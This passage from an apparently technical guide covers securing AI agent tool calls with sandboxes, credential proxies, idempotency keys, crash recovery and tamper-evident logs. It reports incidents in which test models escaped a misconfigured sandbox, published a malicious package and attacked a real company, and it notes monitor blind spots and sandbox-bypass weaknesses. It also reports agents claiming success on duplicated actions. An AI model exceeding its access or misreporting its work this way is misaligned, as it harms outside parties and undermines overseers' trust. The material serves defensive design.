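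Coding agents also base their sandbox limits on policy. On macOS, the Python version of Codex CLI that Wang and Sengupta describe generates a sandbox profile listing the paths and network operations the policy allows. Claude Code merges the paths and domains in its permission rules into its sandbox configuration, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three ready-made profiles for Codex: one allows only reading, one also allows writing to the project and temporary folders, and one removes the local limits.

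Claude Code can also set limits for a single call. In auto mode, Claude lists the network hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. If the classifier approves, Claude Code allows access to those hosts for that command only and removes it when the command ends.

The policy check can only predict what a command will do from its text, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on the running program. Anthropic warns that a rule against a shell command may not match the same program started in a different way. The sandbox's limits apply however the program starts, and they also cover any programs it starts.

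File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could send out private files, and one with open file access could change the system to gain network access. The sandbox must also protect its own settings. Codex and Claude Code both keep some configuration files read-only, even inside folders the agent may write to. Otherwise, a harmless-looking command could edit those files and give the next command wider access.

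A sandbox may cover fewer tools than its users expect. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not its file tools, hooks or local MCP servers. If the shop supplied `issue_refund` through a local MCP server, this sandbox wouldn't limit the tool. Anthropic advises developers who want one boundary around everything to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

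### Confirming the limits before dispatch

The manager should confirm that the limits work, because a sandbox can be missing without anyone noticing. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a developer turns it on but the computer can't run it, Claude Code normally continues without it and applies its regular permission rules. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead. If the sandbox breaks later in the session, the setting also makes Claude Code refuse the commands that should have run inside it. Continuing without a sandbox may suit a developer who is watching the screen, but an unattended agent should refuse to run commands without one.

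Startup checks detect only the problems they were written to detect. Before version 2.1.310, for example, Claude Code didn't check for an Ubuntu security restriction that can stop its sandbox from starting. A more reliable test is to attempt a forbidden action from inside the sandbox and see whether it fails. Anthropic describes one such test, in which Claude tries to create a file in the user's home directory. The developer has to ask Claude to run the command, because commands that developers type themselves usually run outside the sandbox.

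A tool manager could make a similar test before dispatch:

```
function confirm(box, limits):
    if box.can_write(forbidden_folder):      return no
    if box.can_connect(forbidden_server):    return no
    if box.time_limit != limits.time:        return no
    return yes                               # any error counts as no
```

The shop should own the forbidden server and use an empty folder, so that the test does no harm if the limits are missing.

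In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which the limits were missing. Its models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to retrieve a secret from a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and in seven runs the models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside partner had built all the tests. According to Anthropic's first report, in July, neither company had known about the misconfiguration.

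Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because the test machine could reach it. The open connection therefore made the attack possible and was part of why the model treated it as allowed.

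The models' own reasoning was a poor guide to whether the sandbox worked. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later found that some of its monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed this incident because they would also have classified the run as a simulation. A connection test before the run would have checked for internet access without relying on the model's or the monitors' judgment.

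Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. It still treats the models' behaviour as a separate failure, since a model should act safely even when other protections fail. In a wider search of 481 million transcripts, it found no other case as serious.

Testing a sandbox's limits also doesn't help when the limits are too generous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the sandbox would have passed any test of whether it matched its configuration.

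### Where sandbox checks have fallen short

Some weaknesses that developers fixed or documented in 2026 came from checking the wrong thing, or from letting the wrong party change the limits.

Claude Code sends sandboxed network traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination's hostname against an allowed list. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy checked only the hostname and then connected to whatever address it led to, which could be a service on the developer's own machine. The proxy now checks the address as well. Codex has a similar check, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that it reduces the risk without removing it, because Codex may then connect to a different address from the one it checked. This is another check-to-use gap, and OpenAI advises developers who expect such attacks to add controls at a lower level of the network.

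A Claude Code user can forbid commands that fail inside the sandbox from running again outside it. Before version 2.1.285, a settings file in the project could override this choice. This was another weakness, because a stranger may have written the project the agent is working on, and its files shouldn't be able to loosen the user's limits.

Encryption limits what a proxy can check. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program could therefore disguise its real destination, and that allowing a broad domain, such as a code-hosting site, can let a program leak private data.

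### Asking first or running in the sandbox first

Coding agents combine approval and sandboxing in two main orders:

```
Ask first:       policy → person approves → run in sandbox
Sandbox first:   policy → run in sandbox → needs more access? → person decides
```

Codex supports both orders. Under its `untrusted` approval policy, it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Its `on-request` policy follows the sandbox-first order, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes this policy, combined with write access to the project, as the lower-risk setting for local automation. The labels can be confusing, because the desktop app's "Ask for approval" mode runs routine commands without asking.

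Claude Code offers the same choice once the sandbox is on. In regular mode, sandboxed commands go through the usual permission prompts, while in auto-allow mode most of them run without one. In auto-allow mode, the sandbox replaces the prompt from a rule requiring approval for every shell command, so that rule has no effect on sandboxed commands. Narrower rules, such as one requiring approval for `git push`, still apply, as do rules that deny a command.

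Running commands in the sandbox first can greatly reduce the number of approval prompts. Anthropic measured an 84 percent reduction in its internal use of Claude Code. If that holds elsewhere, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight. Anthropic didn't publish the number of commands behind the 84 percent figure or say how many harmful ones went unnoticed.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for Codex inside OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it. Instead of interrupting a person for each of the 720, OpenAI gave them to a second agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three.

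The drop from 720 interruptions to three matches the roughly 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report. This reduction comes from replacing the human reviewer and doesn't measure how many prompts the sandbox prevented. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the reviewing agent doesn't widen the sandbox. The agent only decides on actions that would otherwise wait for a person.

In tests with artificial cases, the reviewing agent caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions, such as transferring data without being asked, and 99.3 percent of actions caused by planted text. It does not review actions that stay inside the sandbox, so their safety depends entirely on well-chosen sandbox limits.

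Users can undo those limits to avoid prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, which removes most of its protection. OpenAI suggests allowing narrow commands, such as `cargo test`, and adding the folders that people need. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

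In the sandbox-first order, a command may already be running when it needs more access. If a sandboxed command in Claude Code tries to reach a new host, it can wait while the user decides, then continue. For other failures, Claude may rerun the whole command outside the sandbox, where the command has the user's full access. The second run repeats anything the command did before it failed. This is usually harmless when compiling code, but a script that had already sent an email would send it again.

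The second run may not need a new approval. A user's rule allowing `curl`, a program for fetching web pages, also allows it to run outside the sandbox, even if the user only meant to avoid prompts for sandboxed commands. Anthropic lets users turn off these second runs or add a rule that always requires approval for them. Permission to run something inside a sandbox shouldn't count as permission to run it outside, so the approval digest should include the sandbox's limits.

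### What a sandbox can't make safe

A sandbox cannot make a wrong refund harmless. The shop must let the tool connect to the payment service, and the tool can use that connection to send a refund for the wrong amount or to the wrong customer. The transfer also happens on the payment service's computers, outside the sandbox, so deleting the sandbox afterward doesn't reverse it.

The same goes for sending an email, publishing a software package or deleting records from a shared database. But the shop can let `convert_photo` run in the sandbox without approval, since at worst the tool spoils one copy of a picture. A harmful file could still do damage after it leaves the sandbox.

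Codex makes a similar distinction. OpenAI says that Codex can ask for approval when a connected app's tool is labelled as having side effects. Codex always asks if the tool is labelled destructive, even if it is also labelled read-only. But a developer could forget to label a refund tool, so the shop is safer if its own policy lists the tools that move money.

### Identity before policy, the key after approval

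The manager must establish the user's identity before the policy check, which depends on who is asking. Credentials still come after policy, because the check requires only an identity, such as "customer 881, through the support agent", and not a key that could move money.

For the refund, the steps run in this order:

1. The manager identifies the customer from the login and the agent from its own configuration. It needs both, because the support agent may have fewer rights than other software working for the same customer.
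2. It completes validation, policy and approval, then confirms the sandbox's limits.
3. It asks for a short-lived token that works only for this tool and this order.
4. It attaches the token to the outgoing request, outside the model's context and preferably outside the sandbox.
5. When the call ends, it deletes the token and cancels it if the service allows.

Confirming that the sandbox works before requesting the token prevents a broken sandbox from leaking it. If the manager crashes before the last step, the token still expires. Some payment services can't issue a token limited to a single order. With those services, the shop has to enforce that limit itself before using the broader key.

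Suppose the manager instead requests a 15-minute token before it asks for approval, and the reviewer takes 40 minutes:

```
10:00   Policy returns "ask"; manager obtains a 15-minute token
10:15   Token expires
10:40   Reviewer approves; payment service rejects the token
```

The shop could avoid this by using a key that lasts a month. That key would still work at 10:40, but anyone who obtained it during the wait could use it, perhaps on orders nobody had approved. If 50 refunds were waiting and each paused run stored the key, there would be 50 copies to protect. A manager that requests the token at 10:40 avoids both problems, and two minutes of validity should be plenty.

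### Four ways to supply the key

There are four common ways to give a tool the authority it needs:

| Method | Can the tool read the key? | What limits the key's use |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Yes | The key's own permissions |
| Placeholder | No | The hosts that may receive the real key |
| Proxy that adds the key | No | The hosts, and any checks on the request |
| Token exchange | Depends on how the manager delivers the new token | The new token's service, permissions and lifetime |

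An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives to a program when it starts. This method of supplying keys is popular because almost every tool can read its key this way. But the variable is normally inherited by any program the tool starts, and a command that prints its environment puts the key into the output, where the model can read it.

A sandbox doesn't necessarily prevent this. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including those that contain keys. Anthropic provides a setting that blocks the files and removes the variables a user lists, but it has no built-in list, so any key the user forgets to include stays readable. Blocking a key also stops any tool that needs it from working.

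A placeholder solves this by giving the tool a harmless value in place of the key. In Claude Code, the replacement works like this:

1. A sandboxed command reads the variable and receives a placeholder that Claude Code created for this session.
2. The command puts the placeholder in its request, as if it were the real key.
3. The proxy outside the sandbox decrypts the request and checks its destination.
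4. If the destination may receive the key, the proxy swaps in the real value and forwards the request.

If the proxy can't decrypt the traffic, the service receives the placeholder and rejects it. The request fails, but the key stays secret. The list of destinations needs more care, because Claude Code sends the real value of most keys without their own list to every host that the sandbox allows. A GitHub token should go only to GitHub, even if the sandbox can also reach other services.

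Anthropic also ignores placeholder settings in a project's own files. These settings determine where the proxy sends a real key, so a stranger's project could otherwise have the key sent to its author's server.

Placeholders don't work everywhere. Programs that use Amazon's cloud sign each request with a secret key, so replacing a placeholder afterwards would break the signature. Claude Code's proxy can re-sign most of these requests, but there are exceptions, such as streaming uploads. On macOS, Claude Code can't put placeholders in credential files, so it blocks the files.

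When only part of a file is secret, a user can supply a pattern that marks that part for replacement. On Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, the sandboxed command can read the real file by default. This default makes sense if the secret is sometimes absent, but a user who isn't sure the pattern will find the secret should choose the setting that blocks the file.

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, also uses placeholders in its agent sandboxes. According to Docker's *Credentials*, some agents check a key's format when they start, so a user can choose a placeholder in the expected format. Docker can also fetch a key from a password manager when the proxy needs it, so Docker's own store contains only a reference to the key.

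If an outbound proxy adds the key, the tool doesn't need to send even a placeholder. The refund tool sends its request without a payment key, and the proxy attaches one before forwarding the request. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for deployments that need stronger security.

A proxy can also check what it is about to authorise. In Claude Code's web version, the git program inside the sandbox uses a limited credential to reach a proxy. The proxy verifies this credential and the request, for example by confirming that the agent is updating only the permitted branch of the code. Then it attaches the real GitHub token. The shop could build the same check for refunds:

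```
request from sandbox:  refund order 5512, $120
approved call:         refund order 5512, $120     → add key and send

request from sandbox:  refund order 5512, $1200
approved call:         refund order 5512, $120     → refuse
```

Without this check, hiding the key gives much less protection, because a misled or faulty tool can still send a wrong request and have the proxy authorise it, even though it can't steal the key. The proxy would then be a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler. Comparing the request with the approved call also catches bugs in the refund tool that change the amount after the earlier checks.

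The proxy approach doesn't work for some programs. Anthropic notes that most database programs ignore the settings that direct traffic through its proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox. In its documentation, Anthropic suggests running them outside the sandbox with the user's full access, which removes the protection. For a business tool, it's probably better to put a small service in front of the database and let the sandbox connect only to that service.

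### Token exchange and the rule against passing tokens through

Token exchange changes what the credential can do, while the other three methods only determine where it is. OAuth, a widely used family of standards for granting access to online services, defines a way to do it in RFC 8693. The manager sends an existing token to an authorisation server and names the service it wants to call. The server returns a new token for that service:

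```
given:      customer's login token + support agent's token
requested:  access to the refund service, permission to refund
returned:   new token for the refund service, valid for 2 minutes
```

The new token can identify both the customer and the agent, which helps if someone later asks who requested a refund. RFC 8693 doesn't specify limits such as one order or $120, so the shop's authorisation server and refund service would have to agree on how to express them. The manager still has to deliver the new token, and it can use a proxy to keep the token out of the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a related arrangement for OAuth logins, where the user signs in on the host computer and the token stays there.

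The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules require this separation between services. An MCP server must accept only tokens issued for it. To call another service, it must use a separate token and must not pass along the one it received.

Suppose the shop's payment service accepted customers' ordinary login tokens, and the agent also used a delivery-tracking server that received the same token. That server could pass the token to the payment service and request a refund, even though the shop gave it access only to look up parcels. With separate tokens, the payment service would reject a token meant for parcel tracking. The token would also identify the server that made the request.

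These rules apply to MCP servers that the agent reaches over the web. For servers that run as local programs, the protocol suggests taking credentials from the environment. A developer who follows the protocol can therefore still have a long-lived key in an environment variable, and may want to use a placeholder or a proxy to protect it.

### Checking permission again at the point of use

Even a narrow, short-lived token shows only that someone issued it. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection such a token gives. They built a system of four agents: a supervisor that assigns a task, a researcher that gathers information, a validator that approves or rejects the action, and an executor that carries it out on a database of emails.

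The executor carries out an action only if two checks pass. It verifies a signed, single-use token tied to the task, and it uses a separate policy to determine whether the action is permitted.

Safin and colleagues used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. In one attack, they replaced the validator with a compromised version that approved everything. Every unsafe action ran without the executor's checks, and none ran with them, although the validator still approved all 24. Three runs of each condition gave the same results.

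They then gave the compromised validator the secret that signs tokens, and tried the two checks separately:

| Executor's check | Result against an attacker with the signing secret |
|---|---|
| None | All unsafe actions ran |
| Token only | All unsafe actions ran |
| Policy only | No unsafe action ran |
| Both | No unsafe action ran |

The token check gave no protection here because the attacker could sign a valid token for any action. The policy check still worked because it didn't depend on the signature. In the shop, someone who broke into the system that issues tokens could create a valid one for any refund, but a separate check at the proxy or the refund service would still enforce the $500 ceiling.

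This experiment is narrower than its results suggest. It compared the two checks in only one run of the 60 tasks, and its main policy came from the same labels used to classify actions as unsafe. Safin and colleagues repeated the attacks with a policy they wrote without the labels, and again no unsafe action ran. But the same group wrote both policies, so the results show that the executor enforced its rules, but they don't establish whether those rules would suit another company.

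In a second attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a fake approval. The validator, which ran on a real language model this time, responded by rejecting all the unsafe tasks but also 49 percent of the safe ones. The executor's check at the end can stop an approved action, but it can't restore a safe one that the validator has rejected. Adding an agent that removed fake approvals from the researcher's summary reduced these mistaken rejections to 7 percent.

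Tokens may still be useful despite the study's results. A signature should stop an attacker without the secret from forging an approval, and a single-use token should stop the same approval from being used twice. Safin and colleagues built the single-use feature but didn't test it. A shop that relies on it should test it by trying to use one token for two refunds, including after restoring the executor from a backup.

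## Recording intent, results, artifacts, state and trace

Now that the sandbox has been tested and the token is ready, the refund tool can run. The manager can make most of its records only after the tool returns a result. It can't store a receipt before the payment service issues one, and it shouldn't add $120 to the order's refund total before the money has moved. The receipt is an artifact, a file that a tool produces. The refund total is part of the state, the stored facts that later steps rely on. The trace is the history of proposals, decisions and outcomes.

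The exception is the record of intent, which must be on disk before dispatch. Otherwise, a crash could leave no sign that the refund may have gone out.

### How a crash turns $120 into $240

Suppose the manager records refunds only after it receives the result:

```
10:40:02   Manager sends the refund
10:40:03   Payment service pays $120
10:40:03   Manager crashes before recording anything
10:41:00   Manager restarts, finds no refund on record, sends it again
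10:41:01   Payment service pays another $120             Total: $240
```

After the restart, the manager's records are the same whether it crashed just before sending the refund or just after the service paid. A staff approval that the manager had already marked as used would block this retry, but refunds of up to $50 have no staff approval. A used approval also doesn't show whether the customer received the money.

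Databases solve a similar problem by writing to a log before they act. *LogAct* (2026), which applies shared logs to agents, points out that this method assumes structured transactions that the database can undo or redo. An agent's action can be arbitrary code, so the manager can't simply reverse it from the log. A dispatch reservation therefore only records that a call may have run, and the manager must then check whether it did.

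```
key = hash(call.id, call.arguments)
save(call.id, key, "about to run")          # reservation, forced to disk
result = service.refund(order, 120, key)    # dispatch
save(call.id, key, outcome(result))         # succeeded, failed or unknown
```

The first `save` has to finish before the next line starts. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, likewise stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes software that logs each call with side effects before the tool starts, but it waits only until the operating system has accepted the data, not until it is on disk. This is enough if the program crashes, but a power failure could still lose the record, so for a refund it's worth waiting for the disk write to finish.

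The manager also has to save the idempotency key, because a retry with a new key would look like a new refund. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) builds the key from the call's identifier and its arguments, as above. If the key were made from only the order and the amount, and a customer returned two $40 mugs from one order on different days, the service would treat the second refund as a repeat of the first.

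What the manager can do with an unfinished reservation depends on the payment service:

| The service supports | What the manager does after a restart |
|---|---|
| Idempotency keys | Sends the refund again with the same key, so the service pays only once |
| Queries but not keys | Looks for the refund, and waits or asks a person if it finds none |
| Neither | Marks the outcome as unknown and asks a person to investigate |

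A query can miss the first request if that request is still on its way. Suppose the manager looks for the refund at 10:41, finds nothing and sends another. If the first request was stuck in a queue and goes through at 10:42, the customer still receives $240.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking before a retry can't rule out a duplicate refund unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Until a late request goes through, every query returns the same answer as if the request had been lost. A manager that resends lost refunds will therefore also resend one that is late enough. If the service guaranteed that every request finished within five minutes and appeared in queries a minute later, the manager could wait six minutes and then check safely. If both requests carry the same idempotency key, the manager doesn't have to wait, because the service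 acts on only one of them. This protection lasts as long as the service stores the key.

Without a key or a query, the shop doesn't know whether the customer has received $0 or $120. Retrying could bring the total to $240, and doing nothing could leave it at $0. The shop should stop, for the same reason that its policy check fails closed, and have someone look at a bank statement or ask the customer.

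Sankar and colleagues designed LeanGuard to be similarly cautious. It writes a reservation before the tool runs and later records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown. A single-use operation becomes unavailable as soon as LeanGuard writes the reservation. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the reservation and any quota it used, and doesn't retry automatically. In the shop, the $120 would still count towards the order's refund total, so the agent couldn't get around the uncertainty by proposing a new refund. But a customer whose refund never went out would have to wait for someone to resolve the problem.

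A reservation doesn't prove that the call started, since the manager may crash between writing it and sending the refund. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, such a call still appears as "outcome unknown" after a crash, and the problem remains open. The tool can also keep running after the manager has stopped waiting for it. In that harness, a running command stopped when the main program crashed in all three crash tests, but it kept running after a user pressed Stop and after a timeout. The manager should therefore make sure the old process has ended before investigating, or the process might send the refund a minute later.

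### Tests of keys, queries and reservations

Li built a simulated set of services, including billing and email, and made their responses fail in controlled ways. Nine recent models attempted tasks there in 25,930 total runs. When only the confirmation was missing, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. When the request was still in flight, the same models duplicated it in 56 percent. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplication rate was 74 percent.

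Adding idempotency keys reduced duplicates far more than waiting longer did. When every write accepted a key, agents used one in 98 percent of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry, which is a good reason for the manager to create the key instead of the model. When software attached keys automatically, 99 percent of runs performed every required action exactly once.

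The agents' reports were also unreliable. In 90 percent of the runs that contained a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The shop should therefore work out what happened from the manager's records and the payment service, not from the agent's summary.

Xu tested the parts separately by crashing an agent runtime at chosen points and comparing its records with those of the target system. The full version had reservations, keys, a check of the target after each crash and a sealed log. It never repeated an action in 200 crash and replay tests, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. Removing parts of the full version gave different failures:

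- Without reservations and the records that go with them, the runtime still produced no duplicates. But in all 170 cases where this could happen, the action had taken effect and the runtime had no final record of it. It recovered from 200 of 300 failures instead of all 300.
- Without the check of the target, there were again no duplicates. But after all 100 crashes between the effect and its record, the runtime couldn't tell whether the action had happened.

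So a key can prevent a second payment and still leave the shop unsure whether there was a first. The full version ran at about a seventh of the speed of an unprotected version. That could matter for a busy database, but a shop that issues a few refunds an hour wouldn't notice. All the tests used one machine and a small test database, so they don't show how a real payment service would behave.

Keys also don't cover every mistake an agent makes while recovering. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined recorded runs and found that a third of the harmful recoveries involved deletions or wrong first-time writes. A key only partly protects against these. For example, an agent cleaning up after a crash could delete a correct refund record because it looked like a duplicate.

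Reusing recorded results is safer than letting the model redo the work. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) does this for agents that write short programs to call several tools. If such a program issues the refund and then fails while sending an email, the system runs the repaired program using the saved refund result. It doesn't call the payment service again, and only the email goes out. If the repair changes the arguments or order of completed writes, the system stops reusing results and makes the agent proceed one call at a time.

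### From the tool's result to the model

Once the payment service answers, the manager still has six steps to complete:

1. Check the result's form and size.
2. Remove secrets.
3. Store the artifact with its hash.
4. Update the state to point to the artifact.
5. Close the trace entry.
6. Return the result to the model as data.

The result of a refund should contain a refund number, a status and an amount, which should be $120. The service may pay the refund and then return garbled text, so if the result is invalid, the manager should record the outcome as unknown and query the service. If it reported the call to the model as failed, the model would probably try again.

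A filter must remove secrets before the manager stores or shows anything, because a token in a log soon ends up in backups too. The filter should leave a visible mark where it removed text. *Resilient Write* (2026) describes a case with no such mark, in which an agent tried to write a file containing text that looked like the start of an API key and a safety filter rejected the write without telling the agent.

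OpenClaw is an agent that people can talk to through chat services such as Discord. According to its *Tool call policy hooks*, a developer can use a hook to rewrite a tool result before OpenClaw saves it to the transcript. After the rewrite, OpenClaw limits the size of the result's structured details, replacing oversized ones with a summary and a flag. Applying the limit last makes sense because a rewrite can make a result longer.

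The manager removes secrets from the receipt before computing its hash, so that the hash matches the stored file. It can write the file under a temporary name and rename it when the write is complete. It then updates the order's refund total to $120 and adds the receipt's location, its hash and the call's identifier.

Storing the artifact first means the state never points to a missing file. Closing the trace entry before updating the state would be more dangerous. If a crash came between the two steps, the manager would treat the refund as finished while the order still showed nothing refunded, and the policy check might allow a second refund.

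The model sees the result last. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* has the same rule, so that if there is a crash, the log contains everything the model has seen. "As data" means the result goes in the field for tool output, separate from the user's instructions. A model can still follow text planted in a receipt, so the next call it proposes has to go through every check.

A crash can happen between any two of these steps, and each leaves something different behind:

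| The crash comes between | What it leaves | How recovery detects and repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation and dispatch | An open reservation and no refund | A query finds no refund, or a retry with the same key completes it |
| Dispatch and the result check | An open reservation and perhaps a refund | The same query or retry returns the real outcome |
| Result check and removing secrets | An open reservation; the result was only in memory | The manager fetches the result again using the key |
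| Removing secrets and storing the artifact | The same, perhaps with an unfinished temporary file | It deletes the file and fetches the result again |
| Artifact and state | A receipt that no order points to | It matches the receipt to the open reservation, verifies the hash and updates the order |
| State and trace | A correct total and an open trace entry | It finds the call's identifier in the order, verifies the receipt and closes the entry |
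| Trace and return | Complete records, but the model has no answer | It finds a closed entry with no delivery mark and sends the stored result |

The manager should not rerun the refund as a new call in any of these cases. If the crash came between recording the artifact and updating the state, the manager must calculate the total from the list of refunds instead of adding $120, or a second recovery attempt could count the refund twice. If the state and trace are in the same database, the manager can update both in one transaction, so a crash can't leave one updated without the other.

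The conversation also needs repair, because the model should receive a result for every call. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, each interrupted call gets either its real result or a placeholder with an instruction to check before repeating the call. If it gets neither, the conversation cannot continue until a person has resolved the outcome.

Sometimes a tool call succeeds but its result isn't recorded. Xu's full version doesn't mark an action as finished without evidence, so when Xu made writes to the evidence log fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. In that situation, the manager should retry the log write without repeating the payment.

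### Calls that never ran

If the shop logs only successful refunds, it won't see that someone asked for $700 forty times and that a policy check blocked every request. It needs records of refusals to notice attacks, find rules that block honest customers, and limit repeated attempts. It also needs to distinguish staff rejections from timeouts, because too many timeouts may mean it has too few reviewers.

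Developers often build such logs with a hook that runs after each tool call, but a refused call may never trigger it. OpenClaw Lab's *Tools + Approvals (Implementation)*, a guide based on OpenClaw's source code from November 2026, found that OpenClaw's hook, `after_tool_call`, runs after both successful results and errors. But the code it describes doesn't establish that the hook runs when OpenClaw blocks a call before it runs or a person denies it.

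OpenClaw's documentation doesn't settle whether the hook runs for refused calls. Its *Hook reference* says the hook observes tool results, errors and duration, but doesn't mention refused calls. It also warns that such callbacks aren't a durable event queue, and that if one fails, OpenClaw logs the error and continues. *Plugin hooks* adds that not every runtime triggers every hook in the catalogue. A shop therefore shouldn't rely on the hook for a complete record.

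OpenClaw offers another place to record these decisions. When a hook that runs before a call asks for approval, it can supply a function that receives the outcome, including a denial, a timeout or a cancellation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that some commands skipped the before-call hooks in versions before 2026.5.6. It rates the problem as low severity, but any log built on those hooks would have missed those commands.

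Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists separate Claude Code events for tool calls that succeed, calls that fail and calls that auto mode denies. A developer who records only the first will have no log of the failed or denied calls. GitHub's *Post-tool use hook* suggests using its hook to log tool executions for auditing, but that hook runs after a tool executes, so the developer needs another way to record refused calls.

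A more dependable design is for the manager to write the trace itself. It opens an entry when the model's proposal arrives, and every path through the program has to close it. If a path forgets to, the open entry reveals the mistake. For the refund, a finished entry might look like this:

```
call          c-7741, issue_refund version 3
requested by  customer 881, through the support agent
arguments     order 5512, $120; digest 9f3c...
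facts used    paid $120, refunded so far $0
policy        version 14: ask, total above $50
approval      staff member 12, at 10:38
sandbox       payment service only; limits confirmed
credential    token t-52, not its value
reservation   10:40:02, idempotency key k-7741
outcome       succeeded at 10:40:03, refund rf-3310
artifact      receipt.pdf; hash 51ab...
```

The entry should include the facts behind the decision because they may change later, and without them nobody could check whether the decision was right at the time. An entry for a refused call ends with the decision and the reason for it. An entry for a malformed call may need to leave out most of the arguments, which could be huge or contain private data.

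A log is also more useful if nobody can quietly rewrite it. AEGIS, the firewall for tool calls, records its decisions to allow, block or hold a call in a chain of hashes:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256(entry n + hash(n - 1))
```

If someone changes entry 40 to hide a refund, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Yuan and colleagues also sign each entry with the agent's key. Anyone who has that key can still rebuild the chain from entry 40 onwards. Xu's log, which uses a shared secret, has the same limit. Cutting off the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that looks valid, so the shop should regularly copy the newest hash to a system that the agent's operators can't change. Hash chains also can't be used to detect a call that the manager never recorded.

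### Undoing a call

Good records also help when the shop wants to reverse a tool call. Some effects can be rolled back, which restores the state from before the call. Others can only be compensated for, with a new action that tries to make up for the old one.

| Effect | Before it becomes final | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| File in the agent's workspace | Discard the new version | Restore the saved copy |
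| Row in the shop's database | Roll back the transaction | Write a correction |
| Refund | Cancel it before sending | Ask the customer to return the money |
| Email | Delete it from the queue | Send an apology |

Compensation has to go through the policy check and approval like any other call. Permission to refund $120 doesn't include permission to reverse the refund by charging the customer's card. Compensation may also be incomplete, because the customer might already have spent a refund or read an email. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

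Since so much is easier before an effect becomes final, it helps to delay that moment. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat a whole task as one transaction, even if it contains many tool calls. Suppose the agent reads an order, writes a note on it, and prepares a refund and an email. Cordon handles the task in these steps:

1. It applies the note to a temporary copy of the files. The agent sees the change, but nobody else does.
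2. It puts the refund and the email in an outbox without sending them.
3. It keeps track of which results influenced which later actions, such as an email written from a private log.
4. At the end, it checks all of this together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the policy.
5. If the task passes, Cordon writes a list of the planned changes to disk, makes the file changes permanent and releases the outbox. If not, it discards everything.

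Recording the trace reveals problems that no single call shows. For example, an agent may read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and send the summary to colleagues. Each call looks ordinary, and the leak is visible only in the path from the log to the message.

In a test of 45 risky workflows, an agent without Cordon caused a forbidden effect every time. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected another five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before any effect became final. The comparison probably favours Cordon, because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around risks that Cordon's transactions are meant to expose and adapted the other defences themselves. On ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

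Cordon was also better at undoing file changes than git, the version-control program many developers would use. In 15 trials where an agent had messed up a workspace, Cordon restored the files in a median of 4 milliseconds, and work could resume every time. Ordinary git resets typically left 73 differences, and work couldn't resume in any trial. Git with an extra cleaning step succeeded in 12 trials, but it didn't restore changed file permissions.

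After a crash, what Cordon does depends on how far the task had got:

| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Nothing has run yet | Abandons the task |
| Some commands have run | Asks a person to review it |
| The final check was under way | Checks again |
| It had written the list of changes | Finishes if the files match the list, otherwise rolls back |
| It had sent an outbox item | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

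An outbox doesn't make external effects reversible. Cordon can commit the file changes together, but it can't do this for a refund and an email on two outside services, so the refund may go out and the email may fail. While Cordon holds an effect in the outbox, the agent doesn't have its result, so it can't quote a refund number to the customer. The transaction also excludes tools whose changes Cordon can't observe.

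### Comparing the outcome with what the shop approved

A call can pass every check and return success but still cause a change nobody approved. Many databases have triggers, small programs that run automatically when a record changes. Suppose the shop marks an order as refunded, and an old trigger also gives the customer $20 in store credit. The arguments were correct and the database reports success, so neither the policy check nor the tool's result shows the extra $20.

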